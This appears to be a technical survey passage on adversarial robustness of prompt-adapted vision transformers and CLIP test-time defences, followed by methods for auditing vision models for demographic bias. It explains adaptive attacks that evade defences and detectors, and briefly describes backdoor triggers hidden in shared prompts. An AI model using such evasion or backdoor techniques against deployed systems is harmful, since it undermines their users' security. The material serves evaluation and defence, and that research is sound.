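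The closest evidence on prompts inside a network comes from Chen and colleagues, who added soft prompts to the language model's input. On captioning, the one task where these prompts worked reasonably well, scores under image corruption were 67.7% and 68.6% of the clean scores, compared with 68.4% for full fine-tuning. Longer prompts raised clean scores on all four tasks but did not reliably raise relative robustness. These prompts resemble VPT in form, but they act after the image encoder has run, so the results cannot show whether learned vectors among the image patches would make the encoder more or less sensitive to blur or noise.

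The content of a prompt can matter as much as its length. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on altered images with three kinds of text prompt. Prompts that didn't describe the alteration gave 78.6% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 50.7% on five shifted datasets. Correct descriptions raised these figures to 79.4% and 51.4%, while descriptions of the wrong alteration lowered them to 73.1% and 47.2%. Mismatched prompts therefore lowered accuracy more than correct ones raised it, and a data pipeline could easily introduce such a mismatch without producing an error message.

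Chance variation between training runs makes small differences hard to interpret. Morelli and colleagues trained SAE-FT three times on each dataset. The standard deviation was 0.1 points for the average over the ImageNet variants, 0.4 for ImageNet-A and 1.6 for new places on iWildCam, where SAE-FT led its nearest rival by only 1.0. VPT is sensitive to the random starting point, so comparisons between VPT models need repeated runs even more. CoCoOp led CoOp by 0.6 points on the ImageNet variants, which would be convincing if prompts varied as little as SAE-FT did on that average, but would mean very little if they varied as much as SAE-FT did on iWildCam.

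## Do attack tests give true results on prompt-adapted models?

An attack test can greatly overstate a prompt-adapted model's robustness if the tester leaves the prompt out when computing the attack. In *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers*, Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024) tested the same adapted model against both kinds of attack. The model correctly classified 87.62% of the attacked images when the attack was computed without the prompt, and 1.15% when the prompt was included in the computation.

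### How an attack works

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. The tester sets a perturbation limit, ε, on the size of the alteration. Under the most common kind of limit, no pixel's colour values may change by more than ε. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 4/255 lets each value change by up to four steps. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, and it depends heavily on ε.

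In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and how it processes an image. The attacker can therefore compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows how to change each pixel to make the correct label less likely. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this once and moves every value by the full limit:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)),

where y is the correct label and L the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. It recomputes the gradient after each one and brings the image back inside the limit whenever a step goes too far. PGD normally does more damage than FGSM, because one large step follows a gradient that may no longer hold at the end of the step.

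AutoAttack runs several attacks, including one that needs no gradients, and counts an image as correctly classified only if the model withstands all of them. It has no settings to tune, which makes it harder for a tester to overstate the model's robustness by running a weak attack.

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training images and trains the model on the results:

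min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖≤ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

In the inner maximum, the attacker searches for the most harmful perturbation δ, usually with PGD. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the resulting images. Both use the function f, and the tester of a prompt-adapted model has to decide which function f is. An adaptive attack uses the full deployed model, including its prompt and any defence.

### Leaving out the prompt

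Eskandar and colleagues adapted a ViT-Base to CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, using two kinds of learned prompt. The first adds vectors to the token sequence before the first layer, as shallow VPT does. The second adds vectors inside the attention step of every layer, and in those runs they also trained the patch embedding, the linear map that turns image patches into tokens. They combined each kind with adversarial training and with TRADES, a variant that also penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its attacked version.

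| Defence and trained parts | Clean | PGD without prompt | FGSM without prompt | PGD with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, input prompts | 93.21% | 87.62% | 78.92% | 1.15% |
| Adversarial training, prompts in every layer and patch embedding | 94.84% | 90.30% | 82.49% | 3.04% |
| TRADES, input prompts | 89.79% | 84.87% | 79.65% | 1.01% |
| TRADES, prompts in every layer and patch embedding | 92.64% | 89.65% | 85.93% | 3.17% |

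The first two attacks follow the gradient of f(x), but the deployed model computes f(θ_p, x), where θ_p is the prompt. The prompt changes the output of the attention layers, so a perturbation that raises the loss without the prompt may not raise it with the prompt. The adaptive attack in the last column is standard PGD with the prompt included at every step.

A tester could have noticed a warning sign in the table without running the adaptive attack. FGSM did more damage than PGD in all four rows, although PGD searches more thoroughly. When a weaker attack does more damage than a stronger one, something is wrong with the test. A tester who ran only PGD without the prompt would have seen 87.62% and had no FGSM result to compare it with.

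### Obfuscated gradients or the wrong function?

Eskandar and colleagues attribute the false scores to gradient obfuscation. A model's gradients are obfuscated when they are useless for finding adversarial examples, so gradient attacks fail even though such examples exist. The researchers describe this case as one of "shattered" gradients, which are incorrect and do not lead towards a higher loss.

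Their own results suggest a simpler explanation: the earlier attacks failed because they followed the gradients of the model without its prompt instead of those of the deployed model. The adaptive attack also uses gradients, and it reduced accuracy to about 1%, so the deployed model's gradients must have been very useful.

This also explains why FGSM did more damage than PGD. Eskandar and colleagues say that the older defences trained the prompt on attacks computed from the frozen model. The prompt therefore learned to resist the kind of perturbation that PGD finds on that model, which is also the kind the PGD test used. FGSM's cruder perturbations were less like those used in training. PGD also fits its perturbation more closely to the unprompted model, which may make it less effective against other models.

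Results from two attacks that use no gradients from the deployed model also fit this account. RayS, which uses only the labels the model returns to repeated queries, left the adversarially trained model with prompts in every layer at 5.06% accuracy. AdaEA, which computes perturbations on other pretrained models and transfers them, left it at 66.55%. Adaptive PGD did slightly more damage than RayS, leaving 3.04%. If the gradients had been obfuscated, adaptive PGD should have failed where RayS succeeded.

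The two problems have different remedies. A tester facing obfuscated gradients needs attacks that avoid or approximate gradients, whereas here standard PGD was enough once the prompt was included. The 66.55% does measure the model's resistance to an attacker who has only public backbones. But that protection disappears once the attacker can obtain the prompt or send the system enough queries.

### How robust can a prompt become?

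ADAPT, the method that Eskandar and colleagues propose, includes the prompt when it generates the training attacks. Its loss is

L_ADAPT = L(f(θ_p, x), y) + λL_adv,

where λ sets the weight of the adversarial part. In one version, L_adv is the usual classification loss (cross-entropy) on the attacked image. In the other, it is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions for the attacked and clean images, which measures how far apart they are. The table compares both with earlier defences on CIFAR-10. PGD is adaptive in every row, and all the prompt-based methods train prompts in every layer and the patch embedding.

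| Method | Trained parameters | Clean | Adaptive PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, prompts | 0.82 million | 94.84% | 3.04% | 1.70% |
| TRADES, prompts | 0.82 million | 92.64% | 3.17% | 4.20% |
| MART, prompts | 0.82 million | 52.28% | 12.10% | 15.25% |
| NFGSM, prompts | 0.82 million | 77.95% | 0.10% | 2.03% |
| ADAPT, cross-entropy | 0.82 million | 79.05% | 38.27% | 19.90% |
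| ADAPT, KL divergence | 0.82 million | 68.43% | 40.21% | 18.05% |
| Adversarial training, full fine-tuning | 86 million | 82.42% | 53.41% | 34.77% |
| TRADES, full fine-tuning | 86 million | 84.02% | 54.19% | 36.48% |

ADAPT is a large improvement on the other prompt-based defences. Eskandar and colleagues call its robust accuracy of about 40% competitive with full fine-tuning, but that figure comes from 10-step PGD. Under AutoAttack, ADAPT with cross-entropy falls to 19.90%, while adversarially trained full fine-tuning scores 34.77%. ADAPT reaches 57% of the fully fine-tuned model's score under AutoAttack, compared with 72% under PGD. The gap remained on a larger backbone, ViT-Large, where the cross-entropy version scored 39.49% under PGD, against 54.67% for full fine-tuning with TRADES.

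AutoAttack did less damage than 10-step PGD to TRADES, MART and NFGSM with prompts. As a worst-case test that includes stronger versions of the same kind of search, it should do at least as much. The same happened for MART and NFGSM on CIFAR-100 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Perhaps the two attacks ran on different samples of images, or part of AutoAttack did not handle the prompt correctly. In either case, AutoAttack missed images that a simpler attack could break. It may have missed some for ADAPT too, so 19.90% is best read as an upper limit on ADAPT's accuracy under attack.

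Much of ADAPT's robustness comes from training the patch embedding as well as the prompts. With cross-entropy loss and prompts only at the input, accuracy was 44.72% on clean images and 15.24% under adaptive PGD. Adding prompts to every layer raised these figures to 67.45% and 26.75%, and training the patch embedding as well raised them to 79.05% and 38.27%. The patch embedding accounts for roughly 0.59 million of the 0.82 million trained parameters. A developer who wants this level of robustness has to change part of the backbone, and so can no longer share one unmodified copy of it between tasks.

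Putting prompts in every layer worked better than putting them only in the first, even with the same number of prompt vectors. Eskandar and colleagues trained 96 vectors, spread over progressively more layers. With all 96 in the first layer, the model scored 27.33% on clean images and 18.34% under PGD. With eight in each of the 12 layers, it scored 40.24% and 25.17%. They suggest that input prompts only change what the vulnerable feature extractor receives, whereas prompts in later layers change the extractor itself.

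ADAPT saves storage but not training time. On CIFAR-10, it took 18 hours to train, compared with 11 hours for adversarial training of the whole network, even though the prompts trained for half as many epochs.

### Does a pixel prompt inherit robustness?

A developer can start from an adversarially trained backbone instead of making the prompt robust. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Visual Prompting* for VP, where the learned prompt consists of pixels. They took robust and ordinary ImageNet models, learned prompts for eight other datasets, and attacked the prompted models with FGSM. The prompted models showed no robustness with an ordinary backbone but a good deal with a robust one. Some of the backbone's robustness therefore carried over to images and classes that its adversarial training had not covered.

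The published percentages look better than they are because Li and colleagues attack only images that the model first classifies correctly. Their "adversarial accuracy" is the share of those images that the model still gets right, so it works like relative robustness and has the same weakness when clean accuracy is very low. Multiplying it by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly under attack:

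| Dataset | Robust backbone and label mapping | Clean accuracy | Share still correct after FGSM | Robust accuracy over all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, random | 3.53% | 75.07% | 2.7% |
| Flowers | ViT-Small, iterative | 14.29% | 21.59% | 3.1% |
| Traffic signs | ViT-Small, iterative | 21.13% | 54.28% | 11.5% |
| Satellite images | ResNet-50, iterative | 58.12% | 47.32% | 27.5% |

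Random mapping assigns each new class to an arbitrary old one before training, while iterative mapping revises the assignments as the prompt is trained. The model with the highest share, 75.07%, has the lowest robust accuracy over all images, and it classifies fewer than 4% of images correctly even without an attack.

A robust backbone also greatly lowers clean accuracy. With iterative mapping, an ordinary ViT-Small scored 77.51% on flowers and a robust one 14.29%. On traffic signs, the scores were 60.96% and 21.13%. Li and colleagues recover a little of the lost accuracy by grouping the backbone's old classes and keeping the highest score in each group before assigning the new classes. On satellite images with the ResNet-50, this raised clean accuracy from 58.12% to 63.10% and left the share that withstood FGSM almost unchanged.

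They also tried adversarial training of the prompt itself, which took about six times as long. On flowers with the ResNet-50, it raised the share of correctly classified images that withstood the attack from 34.36% to 53.27%. Robust accuracy over all images rose only from about 6.1% to 8.6%, because the model classified few clean images correctly. On pets, the share that withstood the attack fell slightly.

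All of these results come from FGSM, the weakest of the standard attacks. They show that a robust backbone helps against a one-step attack, but PGD or AutoAttack would probably give lower scores. A stronger test should alter the photograph before the software adds the prompt, as with corruptions, and compute the gradient through the label mapping as well.

### Defences that act at test time

Other defences try to repair each image, or the model's response to it, at test time, without changing how the model is trained. Several recent ones protect CLIP, including one that learns a new text prompt for every image. They raise the same problem as the prompt experiments, because the defence is part of the deployed system and an attack that ignores it targets a different function from the one deployed.

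Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, introduced test-time counterattacks (TTC). TTC adds weak random noise n to an image and measures how far the embedding moves:

τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖.

Xing and colleagues found that the embeddings of attacked images move unusually little, which they call "false stability". If this movement, measured by τ, is below 0.2, their test-time counterattack (TTC) uses PGD to find a second perturbation that pushes the embedding as far as possible from its starting point. CLIP then classifies the resulting image. At an attack limit of 1/255, TTC raised average robust accuracy over 16 datasets from 2.70% to 39.17%, while clean accuracy fell from 61.51% to 59.75%. At 4/255, robust accuracy was 20.63%, and the stronger counterattack needed at that limit reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet from 59.69% to 34.00%.

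Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, build on test-time prompt tuning, which adjusts CLIP's text prompt for a single image. The system makes a batch of 64 altered views of the image, keeps those with confident predictions, and takes one training step on four learned context vectors. An earlier method, TPT, minimises the entropy (uncertainty) of the average prediction p̄. Sheng and colleagues split that quantity into two parts:

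H(p̄) = (1/B) Σ_b [H(p_b) + KL(p_b ‖ p̄)],

where p_b is the prediction for view b and B the number of views kept. The second term pulls every view towards the average, which an attacked image may have distorted, so R-TPT drops it. R-TPT then averages the predictions of the views and gives more weight to views whose embeddings lie close to those of others. An attacked original usually lies far from the rest and gets a weight close to zero.

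With a ViT-B/16 and an attack limit of 4/255, R-TPT averaged 41.2% robust accuracy over eight datasets, compared with 3.0% for undefended CLIP. The results on the aircraft dataset look faulty, because robust accuracy equals clean accuracy for every method, including undefended CLIP at 23.9%, as if the attack had never run. Xing and colleagues measured 0% for undefended CLIP on the same dataset, even at the smaller limit of 1/255. Without the aircraft dataset, the averages are 0% for undefended CLIP and 43.7% for R-TPT.

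Neither set of headline results comes from an adaptive attack, because both teams computed the perturbations on CLIP without the defence. Sheng and colleagues argue that this is realistic, because attackers rely on public models and do not know what the victim has added. *FPT-Noise* (2025), a later counterattack method, also assumes that the attacker has the weights and gradients but does not know about the defence. That may be true of some attackers, but a test that assumes it measures how well secrecy protects the system. The code for TTC and R-TPT is public, so attackers may learn about the defence.

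Keeping the text prompt secret seems to offer little protection to an undefended model. Sheng and colleagues computed attacks on CLIP with six prompt templates, including "a toy" and "art of the", and CLIP remained vulnerable to all of them. In Eskandar and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the prompt acted inside the image encoder and had been adversarially trained. A text prompt doesn't change the image embedding, so a perturbation that moves the embedding far from its correct position is likely to work whatever the prompt's wording.

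Assuming an unaware attacker also makes comparisons with adversarial fine-tuning unfair. Xing and colleagues list 39.17% for TTC and 26.54% for TeCoA, a version of CLIP with an adversarially fine-tuned image encoder. The attacker had full access to the weights of both deployed models. TeCoA faced the harder test because its defence is in those weights, whereas TTC's is an extra step that the attack ignored.

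### What random noise reveals

In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested TTC, R-TPT and a third defence on eight datasets under the same protocol. PGD at 4/255 reduced undefended CLIP's accuracy from 76.1% to 0.01%. Adding strong random noise to every image, up to 48/255 per colour value, raised accuracy under attack to 60.5% but lowered accuracy on clean images by about ten points. R-TPT scored 61.92% under attack and TTC scored 69.7%.

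If random noise can undo most of the damage, the perturbations must be very fragile. The attack builds them to fool plain CLIP on one exact arrangement of pixels, without requiring them to survive any later change. An attacker who expected noise could average the gradient over many noisy copies of the image and look for a perturbation that works on most of them. A defence that scores around 60% in this test therefore does about as well as random noise does against an attacker who did not plan for it.

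Malik and colleagues also tested the parts of R-TPT separately. Under attack, a plain average over the altered views gave 55.09%, and the weighted average gave 61.55%. Tuning the prompt as well raised this only to 61.92%. In Sheng and colleagues' own tests with a ResNet-50, prompt tuning helped slightly more, raising the result from 44.3% with the weighted average alone to 45.8%. In both cases, nearly all of the robustness comes from the altered views rather than the learned prompt.

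Malik and colleagues propose a better detector as a remedy. They found that under strong noise, the embeddings of attacked images move further than those of clean images, whereas Xing and colleagues saw the opposite under weak noise. Running TTC only on images whose embeddings move a long way raised its clean accuracy from 61.7% to 73.2% and left accuracy under attack at 69.6%. Malik and colleagues consider it appropriate to test against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, because the noise is used only to detect attacks. But the detector is also part of the deployed system, and an attacker who knew about it could search for perturbations that change the predicted label while keeping the embedding from moving much under noise.

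### Stronger attacks and one adaptive test

TTC does badly against stronger optimisation even when the attacker doesn't know TTC is in use. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight test-time defences on 16 datasets in *Backdoor as Probe*. Under PGD with a perturbation limit of 1/255, their own method, BaP, averaged 52.3%, R-TPT 51.2% and TTC 24.5%. They then raised the limit to 4/255 and added an attack they label AutoAttack, although it is only one of AutoAttack's components. The table shows two of their four groups of datasets.

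| Defence | General objects, PGD | General objects, AutoAttack component | Fine-grained classes, PGD | Fine-grained classes, AutoAttack component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TTC | 14.7% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| R-TPT | 36.2% | 28.4% | 46.4% | 42.8% |
| BaP | 57.2% | 35.3% | 43.1% | 17.4% |

R-TPT is much more robust than TTC here, but it takes about 176 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.4 for plain CLIP and an average of 31 for BaP.

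*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) also reports that TTC's ImageNet accuracy collapsed at 4/255, to 2.7% under PGD and 0.3% under AutoAttack. FARE, an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP, scored 46.2% and 45.9% on the same tests. Its clean accuracy was only 48.0%, so the attacks lowered it by about two points, which is a suspiciously small drop. At the same limit, Malik and colleagues measured 25.86% for a FARE model on their eight datasets, and Xing and colleagues measured 3.67% for one they had trained on a smaller dataset. The drop on ImageNet may be so small because the attacks were computed on plain CLIP instead of FARE's own weights. If so, the comparison overstates FARE's robustness for the same reason that earlier tests overstated the robustness of prompts.

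Testing at several perturbation limits can expose weak defences. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports that TTE, a defence that averages predictions over flipped and cropped views, has the best clean accuracy in its comparison, but its accuracy under attack falls to single digits by 4/255 and almost to zero at 16/255. An effective attack should produce a steep fall like this. If a defence's score barely changes as the limit grows, the tester should check that the attack is working before crediting the defence.

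Xing and colleagues do consider an attacker who knows about TTC. They write out an attack that includes an approximation of the counterattack in its gradient, and say that it may break the defence, but they report no result for it. Wang and colleagues did run an adaptive attack on BaP. BaP edits one layer of CLIP so that attacked images produce a strong response p(x) in a chosen direction, and it repairs any image whose response exceeds a threshold τ. The adaptive attack tries to cause a mistake and avoid detection together, by maximising

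L(f(x′), y) − β · max(0, p(x′) − τ).

BaP scores 39.6% on ImageNet at 1/255 when β = 0 and the attack does not account for the detector, but only 27.2% when β = 0.1. At β = 1, the attack puts too much weight on avoiding detection, and the score rises to 34.7%. An attacker could try every setting on each image and keep whichever worked, so BaP's robust accuracy is at most 27.2% and probably lower. The attack also leaves out the repair step, so a fuller test would compute the gradient through that step too, or approximate it as Xing and colleagues suggest for TTC.

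R-TPT needs a similar test, but the test is more complicated because R-TPT learns its prompt from the attacked image, after that image arrives. An adaptive attacker would have to simulate the altered views, the training step and the weighted average, and look for a perturbation that causes a mistake after all three. This takes much more computation than attacking plain CLIP. But since the views provide most of the protection, an attack on the weighted average alone would be an informative start and need less computation.

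### Hidden triggers in prompts

All of these tests assume that the attack is in the image and the prompt is safe. But the prompt can also be malicious, as in the BadCLIP attack, which leaves accuracy on ordinary images intact. Ordinary accuracy tests therefore cannot rule out a backdoor. PGD and AutoAttack cannot rule one out either, because they search for small changes to individual images, and a trigger may lie outside the perturbation limit.

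Developers should treat a prompt from an outside source with the same caution as third-party software, even though it is a small, easily shared file that may look like a harmless setting. They should find out who trained the prompt and on what data, confirm that the file is the one its maker released, and repeat the security check whenever the prompt changes.

For many tasks, it is safer to train a new prompt on trusted data. This removes the risk from the outside prompt, but not the risk from a backbone or training set that someone has tampered with.

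## How is a vision model audited for bias?

A bias audit's result can depend on the photographs as much as on the model. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, used two audit datasets to test software that locates people in images. The software was more accurate for people with darker skin on one dataset and for people with lighter skin on the other.

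### Choosing the use and the harm

An audit begins by identifying what the model is for and whom it could harm. In an audit of errors, the auditor uses images with known correct answers and checks whose images the model gets wrong. An audit of associations looks for stereotypes in tasks that have no correct answer. For example, the auditor gives an image-text model such as CLIP a word like "criminal" and checks whose faces the model ranks closest to it. A portrait doesn't show whether someone is a criminal, so if one group dominates the results, the model has probably learned a stereotype.

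*A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (Berg, Hall and colleagues, 2022) separates representational harms, such as an image search for "nurse" that shows mostly women, from allocational harms, in which people lose access to jobs or other resources. Association audits mainly concern how a model represents people. Errors can harm people more directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States involving a false face match, as of March 2026.

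The model's purpose also determines which results are fair. In *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision*, Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023) ask whether people from different backgrounds would agree on a label, as they would for "wearing glasses" but not for "criminal". They also ask whether the system makes decisions about individuals or collects a varied set of examples. Suppose an archive holds pictures of 700 male and 300 female engineers. If a search should ignore gender, about 70% of its results should show men. If it should show students that anyone can become an engineer, it might be better for half of the results to show men.

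The type of adaptation limits which audits are possible. CLIP with a learned text prompt can score an image against any word, so an auditor can test its associations. A vision transformer with an output layer for tissue types can score only those types, so an auditor has to measure its errors on tissue slides that have each patient's group recorded, and can't use a public collection of portraits.

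### Choosing the images and labels

For models that do look at people, the main public datasets differ in consent, labels and coverage:

| Dataset | Size | Consent | Source of group labels | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 108,501 images | No | Crowd workers | Faces only; two genders and seven racial groups |
| FACET | 32,000 images of 50,000 people | No | Trained annotators | 52 occupations and activities; about 50% of images from Europe and 3% from Africa |
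| Casual Conversations v2 | Videos of 5,567 people | Yes | Mostly the people themselves | Head and shoulders, largely indoors |
| FHIBE | 10,318 images of 1,981 people | Yes | Mostly the people themselves | Faces and whole bodies; 81 countries and areas, with 45% of images from Africa |

Association audits usually use FairFace. Its photographs come from Flickr and show real people, although Berg and colleagues describe them as synthetic and therefore good for privacy.

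*FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) uses photographs from an existing Meta collection. Annotators drew a box around each person and recorded an occupation or activity, apparent age group, gender presentation and skin tone. For FHIBE, Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI paid people to submit photographs of themselves and report their own age, pronouns and ancestry. The images cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal work and the data platform cost roughly another $450,000, or more than $70 per published image in total. Participants can withdraw at any time, and Sony AI promises to replace their images where possible, so auditors who repeat a test should record which version of the dataset they used.

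Many critics object that annotators cannot see a person's gender or race. Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024) warn in their survey, *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*, that most labels for these traits are only proxies based on an annotator's perception. To address this objection, Gustafson and colleagues labelled "perceived gender presentation" instead of gender. They trained annotators in six countries, allowed the answer "cannot be determined", and combined three people's judgements of skin tone because an annotator's own skin tone can affect how they see others.

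Self-reported labels avoid most of this guesswork, but they are not always the most useful. A person detector responds to how someone looks in a particular photograph, so apparent skin tone in that light may explain its errors better than ancestry. To find out whether a system disadvantages a community, though, an auditor needs to know who belongs to it.

Audits are also often criticized for using coarse categories. FACET labels only 95 people as outside the gender binary, fewer than two for each of its 52 classes. Gustafson and colleagues accept that their categories risk erasing some people, but point out that finer ones leave fewer people in each group and so weaken the statistics. In FHIBE, for example, combining age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each, and a single error in a group of nine changes its accuracy by 11 points.

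Detailed labels help explain conflicting results, such as the opposite findings about skin tone from the FHIBE and FACET datasets. Xiang and colleagues found that one detector did better when more of a person's body was visible. Among FHIBE images that showed most of the body, its accuracy did not differ significantly by skin tone, so the gap came mainly from images in which something hid part of the person. People in FHIBE also tend to stand close to the camera and near the centre of the image, which probably helps explain why many models scored better on it than on images from the web. An audit on FHIBE alone could underestimate errors in crowded scenes.

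### Choosing the measure

Let Ŷ = 1 mean that the model gives a positive answer, such as "disease present", let Y be the correct answer and let A be the person's group. The demographic parity difference compares how often the model gives a positive answer in each group:

DPD = max over groups a, b of |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)|.

It doesn't use the correct answers, so it suits subjective labels. Ali and colleagues use it for choices such as "criminal" against "innocent person".

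The equalized odds difference compares errors. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real positives that the model finds, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real negatives that it wrongly calls positive:

EOD = max over groups a, b of max(|TPR_a − TPR_b|, |FPR_a − FPR_b|).

These two measures can't both be zero when a condition is more common in one group, unless the model is no better than guessing. Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of another have a disease, and the model has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% in both. The equalized odds difference is zero, but the model flags 34% of the first group and 18% of the second, so the demographic parity difference is 16 points. Reducing that difference to zero would mean missing more sick people in the first group or raising more false alarms in the second.

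Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy for whichever group the model serves least well:

WGA = min over groups a of P(Ŷ = Y | A = a).

Equity-scaled AUC, a measure from medical imaging, combines overall performance with the gaps. AUC is the probability that the model gives a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one. The equity-scaled version lowers it according to how far each group's AUC lies from the overall value:

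ES-AUC = AUC / (1 + Σ_a |AUC − AUC_a|).

Equity-scaled AUC can rise when a model gets worse for every group. A model with an overall AUC of 0.80 and group AUCs of 0.84 and 0.74 scores 0.80/1.10 = 0.727. A model with an AUC of 0.73 overall and in both groups scores 0.730, although it is worse for both. Worst-group accuracy doesn't have this flaw, but it gives no information about the other groups. Equity-scaled AUC also tends to fall as the auditor adds groups, because each group adds a term to the sum in its denominator.

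Any single number can hide biases that point in opposite directions. Gustafson and colleagues tested CLIP on FACET and compared recall, the share of people in an occupation whom the model recognised. Recall for dancers was 21.7 points higher for people with a stereotypically female appearance, and recall for gardeners was 16.4 points higher for people with a stereotypically male one. Across the 20 classes they list, the average gap is 1.6 points in favour of female-looking people if opposite gaps cancel, but 9.4 points if direction is ignored. Ali and colleagues criticise an earlier audit of image search for letting opposite biases cancel. The remedy is to average the absolute gaps and to publish the result for each class as well.

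### Choosing the threshold

Many models output a score, and the operator decides how high it must be to count as a match or a diagnosis. The choice of threshold can create or remove a gap between groups. The clearest evidence comes from official tests of face recognition, in which software searches a database for the person in a photograph. An important measure is the false-positive identification rate, which is how often a search for someone who is not in the database still returns a match.

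The National Physical Laboratory (2025), a British measurement institute, tested the software that UK police use to search custody photographs. At a low threshold, the rate of false matches was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. The figure for Black people combined rates of 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women, according to laboratory results quoted in a news report in the AI Incident Database. An audit that compared only races, or only sexes, would have missed that Black women had by far the highest rate.

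Raising the threshold can make such a gap disappear. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* describes the laboratory's earlier test of software that scans live crowds. Significantly more Black people than white or Asian people had a false match at thresholds of 0.56 and 0.58, but nobody had one at 0.64 or above.

But a stricter threshold also finds fewer of the people the police are looking for. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces successfully opposed a measure to reduce the bias because it produced fewer potential suspects. Auditors should therefore test the system at the threshold the operator will use, and repeat the audit if that threshold changes. The UK government has since bought different software. According to the Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec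 FaceVACS DBScan ID v5.5*, the replacement can run at settings with no significant variation between groups.

The same gap in error rates can look large as a ratio and small as a difference. *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, published by the Security Industry Association, a trade body, illustrates this with an example in which the false match rate for Black women is ten times that for white men, but still only 0.1%. Whether 0.1% is small depends on the use. It may be tolerable when a phone compares one face with its owner's. If the same rate applied to every comparison in a search of a million photographs, the search would return about 1,000 false matches.

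A 2019 study by NIST, the US standards agency, tested nearly 200 face recognition algorithms on more than 18 million images and found that most performed differently across demographic groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists false positives and false negatives by age, sex and race for newer algorithms, so a buyer can check a particular product instead of relying on the industry average.

### Allowing for uncertainty

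Small groups make audits imprecise. Suppose a model detects a disease in 90% of 500 patients who have it in one group and in 82% of 50 such patients in another. The gap is 8 points, and its standard error is

√(0.90 × 0.10/500 + 0.82 × 0.18/50) ≈ 0.056.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 11 points. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 19 points to 3 points in the opposite direction, so the auditor cannot rule out a gap of zero. This does not show that the model is fair, because the gap could also be as large as 19 points, which would be serious.

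Adding patients to the larger group barely narrows the margin, which would still be nearly 11 points with 5,000 patients in that group instead of 500. The auditor would need about 100 patients with the disease in the smaller group to bring the margin just below 8 points, and about 230 for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size. If 1% of people have the disease, finding 230 patients would require screening about 23,000 people.

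Comparing many groups can also suggest bias where there is none. If a model is truly 90% accurate for each of 20 groups of 50 people, the measured accuracies of the best and worst groups will typically differ by about 16 percentage points by chance. Xiang and colleagues guard against this by comparing only groups with at least ten people and dividing the usual significance level of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Twenty groups form 190 pairs, so the difference between any two groups would need a p-value below about 0.00026 to count as significant. This prevents most false alarms but makes real gaps in small groups harder to detect.

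The auditor should also count people, not just images. FHIBE has about six photographs of each main participant, and a model that fails on one may fail on all six for the same reason. Treating them as six independent tests would make the margin of error too narrow.

### Which faces does a word retrieve?

Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a large association audit in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, using a list of 374 words called So-B-IT. The words cover criminal justice, education and wealth, health, occupation, appearance, behaviour, media portrayal, politics and religion, and the results add a category for stereotypes. The team took words from earlier studies and added about 40% of those suggested by GPT-3.5. They acknowledge that the list has a Western focus.

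For each word, they wrote a caption such as "a photo of a/an [adjective] person" and retrieved the 100 FairFace images whose embeddings were closest to it. FairFace has roughly equal numbers of images for each gender and race, so a model without associations should retrieve a balanced set. They measured the balance with normalised entropy:

H = −(Σ_g p_g ln p_g) / ln G,

where p_g is the share of the 100 images that show group g and G is the number of groups. A value of 1 means equal shares, and 0 means that every image shows the same group. The measure is forgiving of moderate imbalance, since 70 men and 30 women still score 0.88. It also ignores direction, so the team used another measure to see which group a caption c fits best:

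C-ASC(c, g) = (mean similarity to group g − mean similarity to everyone else) / standard deviation of all similarities.

They audited four versions of CLIP:

| Model | Image encoder and origin | Gender bias | Race bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | ViT-B/32, the original model | In between | In between |
| OpenCLIP | ViT-H/14, trained on the public LAION-2B dataset | Most | Least |
| FaceCLIP | ViT-B/16, trained on face images from LAION | In between | In between |
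| DebiasCLIP | ViT-B/16, debiased for gender by the method of Berg and colleagues | Least | Most |

Gender bias was strongest for occupations, and race bias for religion, politics and education. Of the words in the crime category, "terrorist" was closest to Middle Eastern faces in OpenCLIP, with a C-ASC of 1.05. Among words for behaviour, "ambitious" was closest to men and "bossy" to women. Some associations appeared only when race and gender were considered together. More than half of the images OpenCLIP retrieved for "homemaker" showed Indian women.

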